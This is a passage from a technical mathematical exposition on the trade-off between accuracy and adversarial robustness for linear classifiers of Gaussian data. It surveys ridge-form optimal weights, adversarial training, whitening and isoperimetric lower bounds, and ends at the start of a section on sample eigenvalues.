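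The ridge form also shows exactly when accuracy and robustness conflict. Fisher's discriminant and the robust optimum have the same direction only if the factor λ_i/(λ_i + τ) is the same for every direction that carries class signal. All those directions must then have the same variance, which makes μ an eigenvector of Σ. In that case, Fisher's discriminant is the best linear classifier against every budget below ‖μ‖, however widely the eigenvalues are spread. Otherwise, there is a trade-off at every such budget, although it may be tiny. Round covariance is the special case in which every μ is an eigenvector.

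Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study data whose smallest eigenvalue is zero but for which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness still fades. In the linear version of their model, an input is x = Wz, where z is a Gaussian vector with k coordinates and identity covariance, and W maps it into a space of higher dimension d. The class covariance is WWᵀ, which has d − k zero eigenvalues. The class means also lie in the image of W, so the most accurate classifier puts no weight on the directions with zero eigenvalues, and its standardised shift is at most ε divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of W. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that if this singular value grows fast enough with d, the most accurate classifier also attains the lowest possible adversarial error in the limit. They also construct a different classifier for such data whose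 adversarial error stays above its natural error by a fixed amount, so the structure of the data doesn't guarantee that every classifier is robust.

Whether the conflict in the worked example is a trade-off depends on what counts as an adversarial perturbation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) object that the usual definition keeps the original label even when the perturbation changes the true class. They introduce a reference classifier, such as a human observer, and count only perturbations that fool the model but leave the reference's answer unchanged. They prove that if the reference is the most accurate possible classifier, minimising natural error plus any multiple of this revised risk also yields a classifier with the highest possible accuracy. Under this definition, accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict.

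In the Gaussian example, that reference is Fisher's discriminant. Any perturbation that flips the discriminant's output also flips the reference, so the 25-point rise in the table counts as zero. Counting it as zero is reasonable if a shift of 0.18 along the narrow coordinate changes what the object is. If the reference is a person who cannot see the shift, it differs from Fisher's discriminant, and Suggala and colleagues accept that a trade-off returns. Under the usual definition, they need a margin condition to rule out a trade-off: almost no input may lie within ε of the optimal boundary. Gaussian classes always violate this condition because some inputs fall arbitrarily close to any boundary.

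When several classifiers tie for the lowest adversarial error, one can sometimes improve accuracy by choosing the one with the lowest natural error. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which the tied classifiers differ in natural error. This choice is not available for linear classifiers of two balanced Gaussian classes, because each perturbation budget below ‖μ‖ has a single best direction.

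### Regularisation and adversarial training

The ridge form describes the best weights, but a training algorithm might not find them. For Gaussian data with unlimited samples, two common methods land exactly in this family. Let z = yx, which has the distribution N(μ, Σ), and let ℓ be a smooth, convex and decreasing loss such as the logistic loss. With the closed form for the worst perturbation, the average loss that adversarial training minimises is E[ℓ(θᵀz − ε‖θ‖)], and at the minimum

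E[ℓ′ · (z − εθ/‖θ‖)] = 0

Stein's identity for Gaussian variables, E[z g(θᵀz)] = μE[g] + ΣθE[g′], turns this into

μ − εθ/‖θ‖ = kΣθ, with k = E[ℓ″] / (−E[ℓ′]) > 0

which is the same condition as before up to the scale of θ. So adversarial training with any such loss finds the direction that minimises the adversarial error, provided ε < ‖μ‖.

L2 regularisation adds a penalty αθᵀθ/2 to the loss on unattacked inputs. The same steps give a weight vector proportional to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ with τ = α/E[ℓ″]. Each budget below ‖μ‖ therefore corresponds to an L2 penalty of some strength, which gives as robust a classifier as adversarial training does. In practice, adversarial training takes the budget as an input, whereas the penalty strength has to be tuned. Discarding the low-variance principal components is a cruder version of the same idea. With finite samples the correspondence is only approximate,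 since the learner must estimate μ and Σ.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) proposes that adversarial training keeps a deep network's decision boundary from tilting along directions in which the data vary little. The calculation also confirms this for linear models of Gaussian data, because the factor λ_i/(λ_i + τ) shrinks the weights most along those directions, where λ_i is small.

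However, the trained weights also depend on how adversarial training is carried out. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, studies the version that alternates between attacking the current classifier and refitting on the attacked inputs. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε. When the class signal in a coordinate is no larger than ε, the attack moves the coordinate's mean to the other side of zero, and the next classifier reverses the sign of that coordinate's weight or drops the coordinate. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights need not converge. On one synthetic dataset, the alternating procedure reached perfect natural accuracy but zero accuracy under attack. Putting the closed form of the attack into the loss and minimising once avoids the problem, and they prove that this gives zero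 weight to every coordinate whose signal is no larger than ε.

The same thing happens with L2 budgets. In the worked example with ε = 0.18, the procedure starts from Fisher's discriminant, (1, 20), and refits completely in each round. The second weight goes to about 2.0, then 4.2, 2.6 and 3.4, and settles at 3.06. With ε = 0.3, which exceeds the signal in the second coordinate, the procedure eventually alternates between about (1, −10) and (1, 51). The best weights for that budget are (1, 0.84).

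### The data's own metric

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) describes the situation as a mismatch between two distance metrics. The attacker's budget is in Euclidean distance, while the classifier in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which measures a step along each eigenvector of the covariance Σ in standard deviations. In the worked example, a step of Euclidean length 0.1 along the narrow coordinate has Mahalanobis length 1. The two metrics agree, up to a constant factor, only when all eigenvalues of Σ are equal.

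Their theorems concern a slightly different problem from adversarial error. The learner fits a mean and a covariance to Gaussian classes by maximum likelihood, which leads to Fisher's discriminant, and the attacker tries to make each input as improbable as possible under its own class. The attack thus pushes an input away from its class mean, not towards the boundary. If a penalty of strength C on the perturbation replaces the hard budget, the attack raises the loss by

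tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

up to a constant factor. This equals the sum over eigenvalues of (Cλ_i/(Cλ_i − 1))², minus d. For a fixed total variance it is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal. With C = 200, the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 give 3.01, while two eigenvalues of 0.505, which have the same sum, give 0.04.

This expression does not depend on the class mean. If we remove all class signal from the narrow coordinate, so that μ = (1, 0), the loss still rises by 3.01. But Fisher's discriminant now gives that coordinate zero weight, and its error rises by only 4.7 points under attack (from 15.9% to 20.6%), compared with 25.3 points before. So the theorem shows that an uneven spectrum makes a Gaussian density model fragile, but the fragility of the classifier built on that model also depends on where the class signal lies.

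Another of their theorems gives the covariance that the learner ends up with when it trains against small attacks, in a relaxed problem that limits the squared length of the perturbation only on average:

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

Here λ is a multiplier, not an eigenvalue, and it falls as the budget grows. The learned mean is still the true mean. Squaring shows that each eigenvalue of Σ_r lies between λ_i + 1/λ and λ_i + 2/λ. Robust likelihood training thus has nearly the same effect as the ridge form, except that it does not add the same amount to every eigenvalue.

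Ilyas and colleagues also prove that the largest possible angle between the weight vector and the vector between the class means, over all means, can be smaller for the robust classifier. This largest angle depends only on κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. By the Kantorovich inequality, the cosine of the angle between Σ⁻¹μ and μ is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), with equality for some μ. For κ = 100 the largest possible angle is 78.6 degrees, and the actual angle in the worked example is 75.8 degrees. Adding τ = 0.059 to both eigenvalues reduces their ratio to about 15 and the largest possible angle to about 61 degrees.

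### Boundary tilting

The angle between a classifier's weight vector and the nearest-centroid direction is central to an earlier paper, Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which calls it the deviation angle. They define the strength of adversarial examples by comparing each class mean with its mirror image in the decision boundary. If the boundary passes midway between the class means, this strength reduces to the deviation angle. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is then ‖μ‖ times the cosine of the angle, so it shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

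They then show that a classifier can acquire a large deviation angle with almost no loss of accuracy. If the weight vector is tilted towards a direction perpendicular to the line between the means, and the data vary little in that direction, the scores barely change relative to one another and almost every input keeps its predicted label. For Gaussian data with variance 1 along the untilted direction and variance v = 10⁻⁶ along the new one, tilting from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the predictions for 0.2% of inputs. If the untilted weight vector is the nearest-centroid direction, the same tilt brings the class means more than six times closer to the boundary.

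Fisher's discriminant leans towards low-variance directions for a different reason, which is that they carry class signal. Tanay and Griffin separate the cases by accuracy. Adversarial examples of the nearest-centroid classifier are type 0. They are type 1 if a classifier deviates from nearest-centroid by no more than the most accurate classifier does, and a gain in accuracy may compensate for them. They are type 2 if it deviates more, which makes the classifier more fragile for no benefit. In the worked example, Fisher's discriminant is the boundary between type 1 and type 2. The weights (1, 60) lie beyond it, with a natural error of 1.6% and an adversarial error of 35.9%, both higher than Fisher's.

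The deviation angle is a good guide to how long a perturbation must be, but it predicts the error rate at a fixed budget poorly because it does not measure how far the inputs scatter around their class mean. In the table, the weights (1, 3) deviate from the mean direction by 60 degrees but have a lower adversarial error than the mean direction itself, which has an angle of zero.

Their experiments tie the type 2 cases to overfitting. In one toy problem, the left half of every image is noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A regularised support vector machine had a deviation angle of about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the machine separated all the training images, including the random ones, by tilting about 87 degrees, and barely visible perturbations were then enough to make it misclassify images. On threes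 and sevens from the MNIST digit images, weakening the regularisation in seven steps raised the angle from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. Below that level, test error rose and low-variance components increasingly dominated the weights. The weights never tilted into directions with no variance, because there is nothing to overfit in those directions.

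### Why whitening does not help

If unequal eigenvalues cause the problem, one option is to equalise them before training by whitening the inputs. Whitening replaces each input x by Σ^(−1/2)x, which makes the class covariance the identity matrix. The eigenvalue spread is then 1, and the two bounds seem to coincide.

Whitening gives the data equal variance in every direction, but an attacker can move the whitened input equally far in every direction only if the budget is a length in the whitened space. A real attacker perturbs the original input by δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In the whitened space, the perturbation becomes u = Σ^(−1/2)δ and the constraint becomes uᵀΣu ≤ ε². The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid whose half-axis along eigenvector i has length ε/√λ_i, so it is longest in the directions that had the least variance before whitening.

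In the worked example, the whitened class mean is (1, 2), so the narrow coordinate now looks twice as good as the other. Whitening also turns the attacker's disc of radius 0.18 into an ellipse with half-axes of 0.18 and 1.8. Fisher's discriminant points along (1, 2) in these coordinates, and the ellipse extends 1.61 units in that direction. This matches the standardised shift in the table because whitening changes the units but not the classifier or its errors.

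Whitening can also remove the benefit of L2 regularisation. In the whitened space the eigenvalues are all equal, and an L2 penalty adds the same constant to each, so it rescales the weights without changing their direction. Mapped back to the original space, the solution is Fisher's discriminant, up to scale, whatever the strength of the penalty. In terms of the original weights, the penalty is on θᵀΣθ, the variance of the score, so it barely penalises weight on a low-variance direction.

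Tanay and Griffin found an extreme case of this on the threes and sevens. They whitened the images by principal component analysis and trained a support vector machine, choosing the regularisation for the best performance. The test error was only 1.5%, but the weight vector was orthogonal to the nearest-centroid direction to within rounding, and the distance between an image and its adversarial example was of the order of 10⁻¹⁸. Numerical error had left small variances in components that should have had none, and whitening greatly amplified them. They note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would prevent this. Normalising each pixel separately was less drastic but still gave a deviation angle of about 86 degrees, with a test error of 1.2%.

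### Is the data or the training at fault?

Tanay and Griffin suspect that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of type 2, a product of overfitting that better regularisation might cure. Ilyas and colleagues disagree, arguing that vulnerable classifiers use patterns that do predict the label on new data. To test this, they slightly perturbed CIFAR-10 training images so that an ordinary network assigned each one to another class, then relabelled each image with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person. Networks trained only on these images nevertheless reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when the new class was a fixed function of the old one. Training on the original images gave 95.3%, and chance is 10%. The perturbations must therefore have carried information that generalises, which pure overfitting would not produce.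 Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that this rules out other causes.

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tried to distinguish between the two explanations by building image datasets for which they could compute the most accurate classifier. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, and sampled new images from the mixtures. Each Gaussian had large variance in a few directions and small variance in all the others. They measured the average L2 length of the perturbations needed to fool each classifier. For the faces, perturbations shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible, and those around 3 changed the picture noticeably.

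Their theory depends on asymmetry between the classes, which differs from eigenvalue spread. If the variance of one class shrinks to zero in some direction while the other's stays positive, almost every input of the narrow class becomes arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. If all components share the same small variance and the same large variance, the most accurate classifier is robust up to half the distance between the classes' subspaces, even as the small variance goes to zero and the spread to infinity. This agrees with the limit of Fisher's discriminant above, where an attacker needs a perturbation of at least |μ_i| however narrow the data are. On the datasets separating male from female faces, fooling the optimal classifier took an average perturbation of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one.

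The symmetric datasets can be used to test training methods because a classifier that is both accurate and robust is known to exist for each one. Convolutional networks failed to learn such a classifier on any of the 15 datasets. For smiling against unsmiling faces, the optimal classifier withstood an average perturbation of 3.14, while the network withstood only 0.86. Changing the network's size or training it on up to a million images made no real difference. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, reached 2.23 on the same data. Richardson and Weiss conclude that the training method causes the lack of robustness in these cases. They contrast this with the results of Ilyas and colleagues, whose networks became robust once the training data no longer contained fragile patterns.

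Richardson and Weiss agree with Tanay and Griffin that regularisation is needed, but with two reservations. Asymmetric data make even the perfect classifier fragile, without any overfitting. Regularisation was also not enough for the linear support vector machine, which was the most fragile method on the smiling faces, at 0.58. Richardson and Weiss attribute this failure to its flat boundary, since the optimal boundary for those data is curved. These results do not establish how symmetric real photographs are. The real face and CIFAR-10 images gave the same ranking of methods, but the kernel machine's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7% below that of the networks, so part of its robustness there may come from sacrificing accuracy.

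For a linear classifier of Gaussian classes with known μ and Σ, one can split the adversarial error exactly by cause. The overfitted weights (1, 60) from the worked example have an adversarial error of 35.9%. About 16.2 points of this are unavoidable, because no linear classifier can do better on these data at this budget. Another 10.4 points come from aiming for natural accuracy, since Fisher's discriminant, the linear classifier with the best natural accuracy, has an adversarial error of 26.6%. The remaining 9.3 points come from poor training, and a learner that still aimed for natural accuracy but recovered μ and Σ perfectly would remove only these.

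## Theorems that assume less: any classifier, and data that are not Gaussian

The bounds so far concern linear classifiers of Gaussian data. The lower eigenvalue bound holds for any classifier of Gaussian data, but the upper bound requires a linear one. If the data are not Gaussian, the mean and covariance still limit a linear classifier's adversarial error, but they no longer determine how much of that error the attack causes.

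### Every classifier of Gaussian classes

Suppose the inputs of class +1 have the distribution N(μ, Σ), and let E be the set of points that a classifier of any kind, such as a deep network, labels −1. The probability of E is the natural error of the class, P₊. The attacker can cause an error on every input within distance ε of E. These inputs form the ε-expansion of E, and its probability is the adversarial error of the class, P'₊. For a given natural error, the least possible adversarial error therefore depends on which sets of that probability grow least when expanded.

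For the standard Gaussian N(0, I), the answer is half-spaces. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, states that

P(ε-expansion of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε)

with equality if E is a half-space. For example, a half-space with probability 5% grows to 26.0% when ε = 1. If the same 5% is split between two opposite tails, it grows to 33.7%. In 784 dimensions, the 5% of points farthest from the origin grow to about 41%, because the lengths of Gaussian vectors vary so little that a step of 1 reaches deep into the bulk of them.

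Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extend the inequality to any mean and covariance. For L2 perturbations their result is

P'₊ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P₊) + ε/√λ_max)

The proof whitens the data, which turns N(μ, Σ) into N(0, I). A step of length ε/√λ_max in the whitened space is a step of length at most ε in the original space, because undoing the whitening stretches vectors by at most √λ_max. The expansion of E therefore contains every point within ε/√λ_max of E in the whitened space, where the standard inequality applies. Equality holds if E is a half-space whose normal is an eigenvector for λ_max.

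This is the lower eigenvalue bound from the Gaussian theory, now without any assumption about the classifier. It holds for each class separately, with that class's own covariance matrix if the two differ. As in the linear case, inserting the overall natural error can give a false bound. A safe version for two equally likely classes with the same λ_max and P_e ≤ 1/2 is

P'_e ≥ ½Φ(Φ⁻¹(2P_e) + ε/√λ_max)

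which covers the worst case, where all the errors fall in one class. In the earlier example with natural errors of 2% and 30% and a shift of 1, this gives 35.1%, safely below the true 41.4%.

Prescott and colleagues state their theorem for attackers bounded in any p-norm with p ≥ 2, including those who may change each coordinate by up to ε. The general version's constant is a matrix norm of Σ^(1/2), which is hard to compute for most p. But the L2 version already covers these attackers, since they can make every perturbation that an L2 attacker with the same ε can. It is also at least as strong as the general one, because no induced norm of Σ^(1/2) is smaller than √λ_max.

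They tested the theory on 30,000 samples from N(0, I) in 784 dimensions, allowing each coordinate to change by up to 1. Their search over half-spaces found one that covered 5.2% of the test samples, and 26.4% after it was expanded to include every point that such changes could move into it. This is close to the exact minimum of 26.0% for a region that starts at 5%. An earlier method, which built regions from rectangular boxes, found one that covered 6.2% and expanded to 89.8%. They then used the half-space search to estimate limits for image datasets.

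### Why the upper bound needs a linear classifier

The isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on adversarial error in terms of natural error, but there is no corresponding upper bound, because a set of tiny probability can lie close to almost every point. Suppose a class has distribution N(m, 1) on a line, and a classifier mislabels intervals of width 0.002 spaced 0.2 apart. Its natural error is about 1%. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can reach a mislabeled interval from any point, so the adversarial error is 100%. A linear classifier with the same natural error would have an adversarial error of 1.3%.

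Smooth formulas can produce the same effect. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that outputs the sign of the product x₁x₂⋯x_k. An input is close to the classifier's boundary if any coordinate is close to zero. With k = 100 and standard Gaussian inputs, 55% of inputs lie within 0.01 of the boundary, compared with 0.8% for a half-space through the origin.

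### Errors relative to a true labelling rule

Prescott and colleagues assume a true labelling rule that gives every point exactly one label, and their adversarial risk counts an attack as successful if the classifier disagrees with the rule *at the perturbed point*. The adversarial error P'_e used here instead compares the classifier's output with the label of the original input. As they note, the two definitions agree if no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Their definition does not apply when the same input can have either label, as with overlapping Gaussian classes. The inequality still applies to the decision regions within each class, as above, because it is a statement about sets.

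The choice of definition also affects which error region expands least. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that, for an equal mixture of two Gaussian classes with spherical covariance, where the most accurate classifier defines the true labels, this region is a half-space on the far side of one of the classes. For example, with means of ±2 and a variance of 1, the best region with probability 5% begins 3.28 from the true boundary and grows to 19.5% at ε = 1. A region of the same probability right next to the boundary grows to 27.7%.

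The inputs in the first region are the easiest to classify, so no sensible learner would misclassify only those. Zhang and Evans conclude that a limit computed from the inputs alone, without labels, can be far too optimistic. The class-by-class bound uses labels, but it does not depend on the position of the other class. In the worked example from the previous section (Σ = diag(1, 0.01), μ = (1, 0.2), ε = 0.18), the lowest possible natural error is 1.3%. At that natural error, the bound only rules out an adversarial error below 2.0%, but no classifier gets below 16.2%.

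*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) separates bounds of this kind, which derive adversarial error from natural error, from bounds that hold even for a classifier with no natural error. The second kind relies on the fact that if an input of class +1 and an input of class −1 are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. The lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack rises as more of the two classes can be paired this way.

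### The most robust classifier of any kind

For Gaussian classes, the pairing argument shows that the most robust linear classifier is also the most robust of all classifiers. Let θ = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ be the most robust weight vector for a budget ε < ‖μ‖. Suppose the attacker subtracts εθ/‖θ‖ from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The attacked classes are still Gaussian with covariance Σ, and their means are ±(μ − εθ/‖θ‖), which equal ±Σθ by the condition that defines θ. The most accurate classifier of any kind for the attacked data is Fisher's discriminant for these means, which is Σ⁻¹Σθ = θ.

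Every classifier's adversarial error is at least its error against this one attack, and no classifier has a lower error against it than θ. For θ, this attack is the worst one within the budget, so no classifier has a lower adversarial error than θ. In the worked example, then, even a deep network cannot have an adversarial error below 16.2%.

The argument also works when the classes are not equally likely. The direction of θ stays the same, and the boundary moves to θᵀx = ½ln(π₋/π₊). Dobriban and colleagues credit Dan and colleagues with the method of shifting the means, and report that Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal had already proved that linear classifiers are optimal for equally likely classes with any common covariance.

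Dobriban and colleagues use a different proof for two classes with round covariance and reach a stronger conclusion. For any classifier, some linear classifier with weight vector μ has natural and adversarial errors that are no higher. They replace each class's error region with a half-space of the same probability whose boundary is perpendicular to μ. By the isoperimetric inequality, an attack adds no more probability to either half-space than to the region it replaces. They then use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, to show that the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. A linear classifier with its boundary anywhere in their overlap makes no more errors than the original in either class, with or without an attack.

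### The largest or the smallest eigenvalue

In an appendix, Dobriban and colleagues extend this result to some other covariance matrices, and there they seem to contradict Prescott and colleagues. They assume that μ is an eigenvector for the *smallest* eigenvalue of Σ, and claim in their proof sketch that half-spaces perpendicular to such eigenvectors expand least. According to Prescott and colleagues, the half-spaces that expand least are perpendicular to eigenvectors for the *largest* eigenvalue.

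The standardised shift shows that Prescott and colleagues are right. For a half-space with normal w, it is ε‖w‖/√(wᵀΣw), which is smallest when the data vary most along w. In the worked example, a natural error of 5% grows to 7.1% if the half-space's normal points along the wide coordinate, and to 56.2% if it points along the narrow one.

The proof sketch in the February 2022 version has an error in the change of coordinates. After whitening, the attacker's ball becomes an ellipsoid, which moves the boundary of the half-space vᵀz ≤ c by ε‖Σ^(−1/2)v‖. The sketch has ε‖Σ^(1/2)v‖ instead, which reverses the order of the eigenvectors.

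The theorem's conclusion nevertheless survives with a small correction. By the shifted-means argument, whenever μ is an eigenvector of Σ, with any eigenvalue λ, the best classifier is

sign(xᵀμ(1 − ε/‖μ‖) − λq/2), where q = ln(π₋/π₊)

The printed formula has √λ in place of λ. The two versions agree when the classes are equally likely (q = 0) or when λ = 1. Otherwise √λ cannot be right, because xᵀμ and λ are both squared lengths and √λ is a length.

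With three classes, the best classifier can change abruptly as one class becomes rarer. Dobriban and colleagues consider Gaussian classes with their means on a line. If the region for the middle class is less than 2ε wide, the attacker can push every input out of it, so the region only causes errors in the other two classes. Once the middle class is rare enough, the best classifier never predicts it. They prove this for classifiers that divide the line into intervals. It is still a conjecture that such classifiers are always the best, and they prove it only when the middle class is sufficiently rare.

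### Only the mean and covariance

Suppose now that we know the mean μ and covariance Σ of class +1, but not the shape of the distribution. An attack on a linear classifier succeeds if the signed distance is at most ε, which is k standard deviations below its mean, with

k = (θᵀμ − ε‖θ‖) / √(θᵀΣθ)

If k is positive, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives

P'_e ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

for each class, and so for the overall error if the other class has mean −μ and the same covariance. To prove it, let D be the amount by which the signed distance falls below its mean, in standard deviations, so that D has mean 0 and variance 1. For any t ≥ 0, the event D ≥ k implies (D + t)² ≥ (k + t)², which has probability at most (1 + t²)/(k + t)² by Markov's inequality. Setting t = 1/k gives 1/(1 + k²).

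No better bound is possible from this information alone. Let D equal k with probability 1/(1 + k²) and −1/k otherwise. Then D has mean 0 and variance 1, and the attack succeeds with probability exactly 1/(1 + k²). Adding independent variation in the directions that do not affect the score can give the inputs any required covariance matrix.

Without the Gaussian assumption, guaranteeing an adversarial error of at most 1% requires k ≈ 9.95, compared with 2.33 for Gaussian data. The table gives the guarantees for three classifiers from the worked example.

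| Weight vector | k | Adversarial error, Gaussian data | Guarantee for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 20), Fisher's discriminant | 0.62 | 26.6% | 72.0% |
| (1, 3) | 0.99 | 16.2% | 50.6% |
| (1, 0.2), mean direction | 0.86 | 19.6% | 57.7% |

The ranking is the same in both columns because the values in each depend only on k and fall as k rises. The ridge form (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ maximises k, so the weight vector that is best for Gaussian data also gives the best guarantee when the distribution is unknown.

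The guarantee limits the total adversarial error, but the covariance alone gives no lower bound on how much of that error the attack adds. Suppose the signed distance has mean 1 and variance 1. For Gaussian data, the natural error is 15.9%, and an attack with a budget of 1 raises it to 50%. But the signed distance could also equal −1.30 with probability 15.9% and 1.43 otherwise, which gives the same mean, variance and natural error. Every correctly classified input is then 1.43 from the boundary, so an attack with a smaller budget adds no error.

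It gives no useful upper bound either. If the signed distance equals 0.05 with probability 99% and about 10.1 with probability 1%, its variance is 1 and the natural error is zero. An attack with a budget of 0.1 raises the error to 99%. For Gaussian data with this variance, the error could rise by at most 4 percentage points. The rare distant inputs make the variance large, although almost all the inputs are only 0.05 from the boundary.

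### Log-concave classes

Ruling out such examples requires an assumption that prevents too many inputs from concentrating in one place. A common one is that each class has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Gaussian and exponential distributions are log-concave, as are uniform distributions on convex sets. If a class has a log-concave density, the signed distances of its inputs from any linear boundary also have a log-concave distribution.

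A log-concave density on the line with standard deviation r is never larger than 1/r. Let I(p) be the height of the density at the point with probability p to its left. The slope of I is the slope of the log-density, which never increases, so I is concave. If the density has its maximum M at p₀, the graph of I lies on or above the two straight lines that rise from 0 at p = 0 to M at p₀ and fall to 0 at p = 1. These lines describe a density that decays exponentially on both sides of its peak and has variance (p₀² + (1 − p₀)²)/M². Because I is at least as high as these lines at every p, the quantiles of the original distribution are at least as close together as those of the exponential one. Its variance r² is therefore at most (p₀² + (1 − p₀)²)/M², which is at most 1/M².

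The signed distance therefore falls between 0 and ε with probability at most ε/r, so

P'_e − P_e ≤ ε/√λ_min

for every linear classifier of log-concave classes. With unequal class covariances, λ_min is the smaller of their smallest eigenvalues. For small budgets, this is about 2.5 times the Gaussian ceiling of 0.4ε/√λ_min. The worst case is a density that jumps to its maximum and then decays exponentially. If the signed distance is symmetric about its mean, p₀ = 1/2 and the ceiling drops to about 0.71ε/√λ_min.

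Log-concavity also restores a lower bound for linear classifiers, though a weak one. The same two lines show that the probability to the left of a point grows at a relative rate of at least M until it reaches 1/2. Since M is at least 1/(√12·r) for any density, a class with natural error P₊ has

P'₊ ≥ P₊ exp(0.29ε/√λ_max)

as long as the right-hand side is at most 1/2. A natural error of 5% and a shift of 1 give 6.7%, compared with 26.0% for Gaussian data. The attack therefore always adds some errors if the classifier already makes some, which two-point distributions had shown to be false in general.

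Lange and Vasilyan use a related property in an algorithm for learning robust classifiers. They assume that the distribution of all inputs together, rather than of each class, is log-concave with mean zero, identity covariance and light tails. The probability that an input lies within ε of a half-space's boundary, on either side, is then at most proportional to ε. The covariance eigenvalues all equal 1, so the density bound above limits this probability to 2ε.

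Assuming that all the inputs together have a log-concave distribution is restrictive when the classes are well separated. For example, an equal mixture of N(m, 1) and N(−m, 1) is log-concave only if m ≤ 1, and the natural error is then at least 15.9%. Assuming log-concavity within each class avoids this problem.

Lange and Vasilyan address a computational difficulty. With no assumption on how the labels arise, the fastest known method for finding a classifier nearly as accurate as the best half-space returns the sign of a polynomial rather than a half-space, and this classifier may be as fragile as the product of coordinates above. Their method fits a polynomial while limiting how often random noise changes its output. It then splits the inputs into four parts and applies a different threshold to the polynomial in each. Finally, it changes the label of any point where random perturbations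 flip the output too often. For an accuracy parameter η, the resulting classifier's error is within O(η) of the best half-space's, and at most a fraction O(ε + η) of inputs lie within ε of its boundary. The running time matches that of the ordinary method up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, but it still grows as d to a power of roughly 1/η².

### A limit from the distance between class means

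Fawzi and colleagues limit the robustness of linear classifiers without using the covariance. They assume that every input has length at most M. For two equally likely classes with means μ and −μ and a boundary through the origin, they prove that

average distance to the boundary ≤ ‖μ‖ + 2M·P_e

The average signed distance, which counts misclassified inputs as negative, is θᵀμ/‖θ‖, which is at most ‖μ‖. Converting signed distances to ordinary ones adds twice the distance of each misclassified input to the total, and that distance is at most M. The same argument gives a looser bound when there is an offset or the classes are unequal. If the means are close together, an accurate linear classifier cannot keep the data far from its boundary on average, however the data are scattered.

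Markov's inequality turns this into a statement about the adversarial error:

P'_e ≥ 1 − (‖μ‖ + M·P_e)/ε

This is informative only for budgets above ‖μ‖ + M·P_e. It can still be useful where the eigenvalue bound gives no information, most clearly when the natural error is zero. In the bright-line images, ‖μ‖ = √d·a, and the brightness-summing classifier exactly reaches the limit on the average distance. The lower eigenvalue bound is zero for these images, which are not Gaussian in any case.

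Even a modest natural error can make the limit too loose to be useful if M is large. Fawzi and colleagues trained a support vector machine on images of fours and fives, all of length 1, and it misclassified 4.8% of them. The error term in the limit is then at least 0.096, which exceeds the measured average distance of 0.08, and the limit also adds the distance between the means.

For Gaussian classes, the distance between the means gives a better bound that needs no M. Let t = −Φ⁻¹(P_e), and suppose P_e is below 1/2. The class mean lies t standard deviations from the boundary. That distance is at most ‖μ‖, so the standard deviation along θ is at most ‖μ‖/t and the standardised shift is at least εt/‖μ‖. Hence

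P'_e ≥ Φ((1 − ε/‖μ‖)Φ⁻¹(P_e))

for every linear classifier with its boundary midway between the means. Equality holds if θ is parallel to μ. This bound is higher than the lower eigenvalue bound exactly when ‖μ‖ < t√λ_max, that is, when the classifier is too accurate for the data to vary along θ as much as they do along their longest axis.

For Fisher's discriminant in Picot and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the bound from the means is 80.5%, close to the true value of 81.7% and far above the eigenvalue bound of 45.6%. For the classifier with the least adversarial error, the eigenvalue bound is better, at 65.6% against 61.8%. Both bounds are far too low for Fisher's discriminant in the worked example, where the discriminant relies mostly on the narrow coordinate. They are 2.0% and 3.3%, and the true value is 26.6%.

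The limit from the means applies only to linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues show this with the bright-line task on images of 2 by 2 pixels. The quadratic score x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ detects the orientation of the line and makes no errors on unperturbed images. The average distance from an image to its decision boundary is 1/√2 whatever the brightness offset a, whereas the limit for perfectly accurate linear classifiers is 2a.

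## Large-dimension theory and simulation: classifiers learned from finite samples

The results so far treat the class mean μ and covariance Σ as known. In practice, a learner estimates both from n samples, and the estimates can be poor unless n is much larger than the number of dimensions d. The errors distort the eigenvalues in the bounds and turn the learned weight vector away from the best direction. Theorists usually study these effects by letting n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, because the errors then converge to predictable values.

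### Sample eigenvalues

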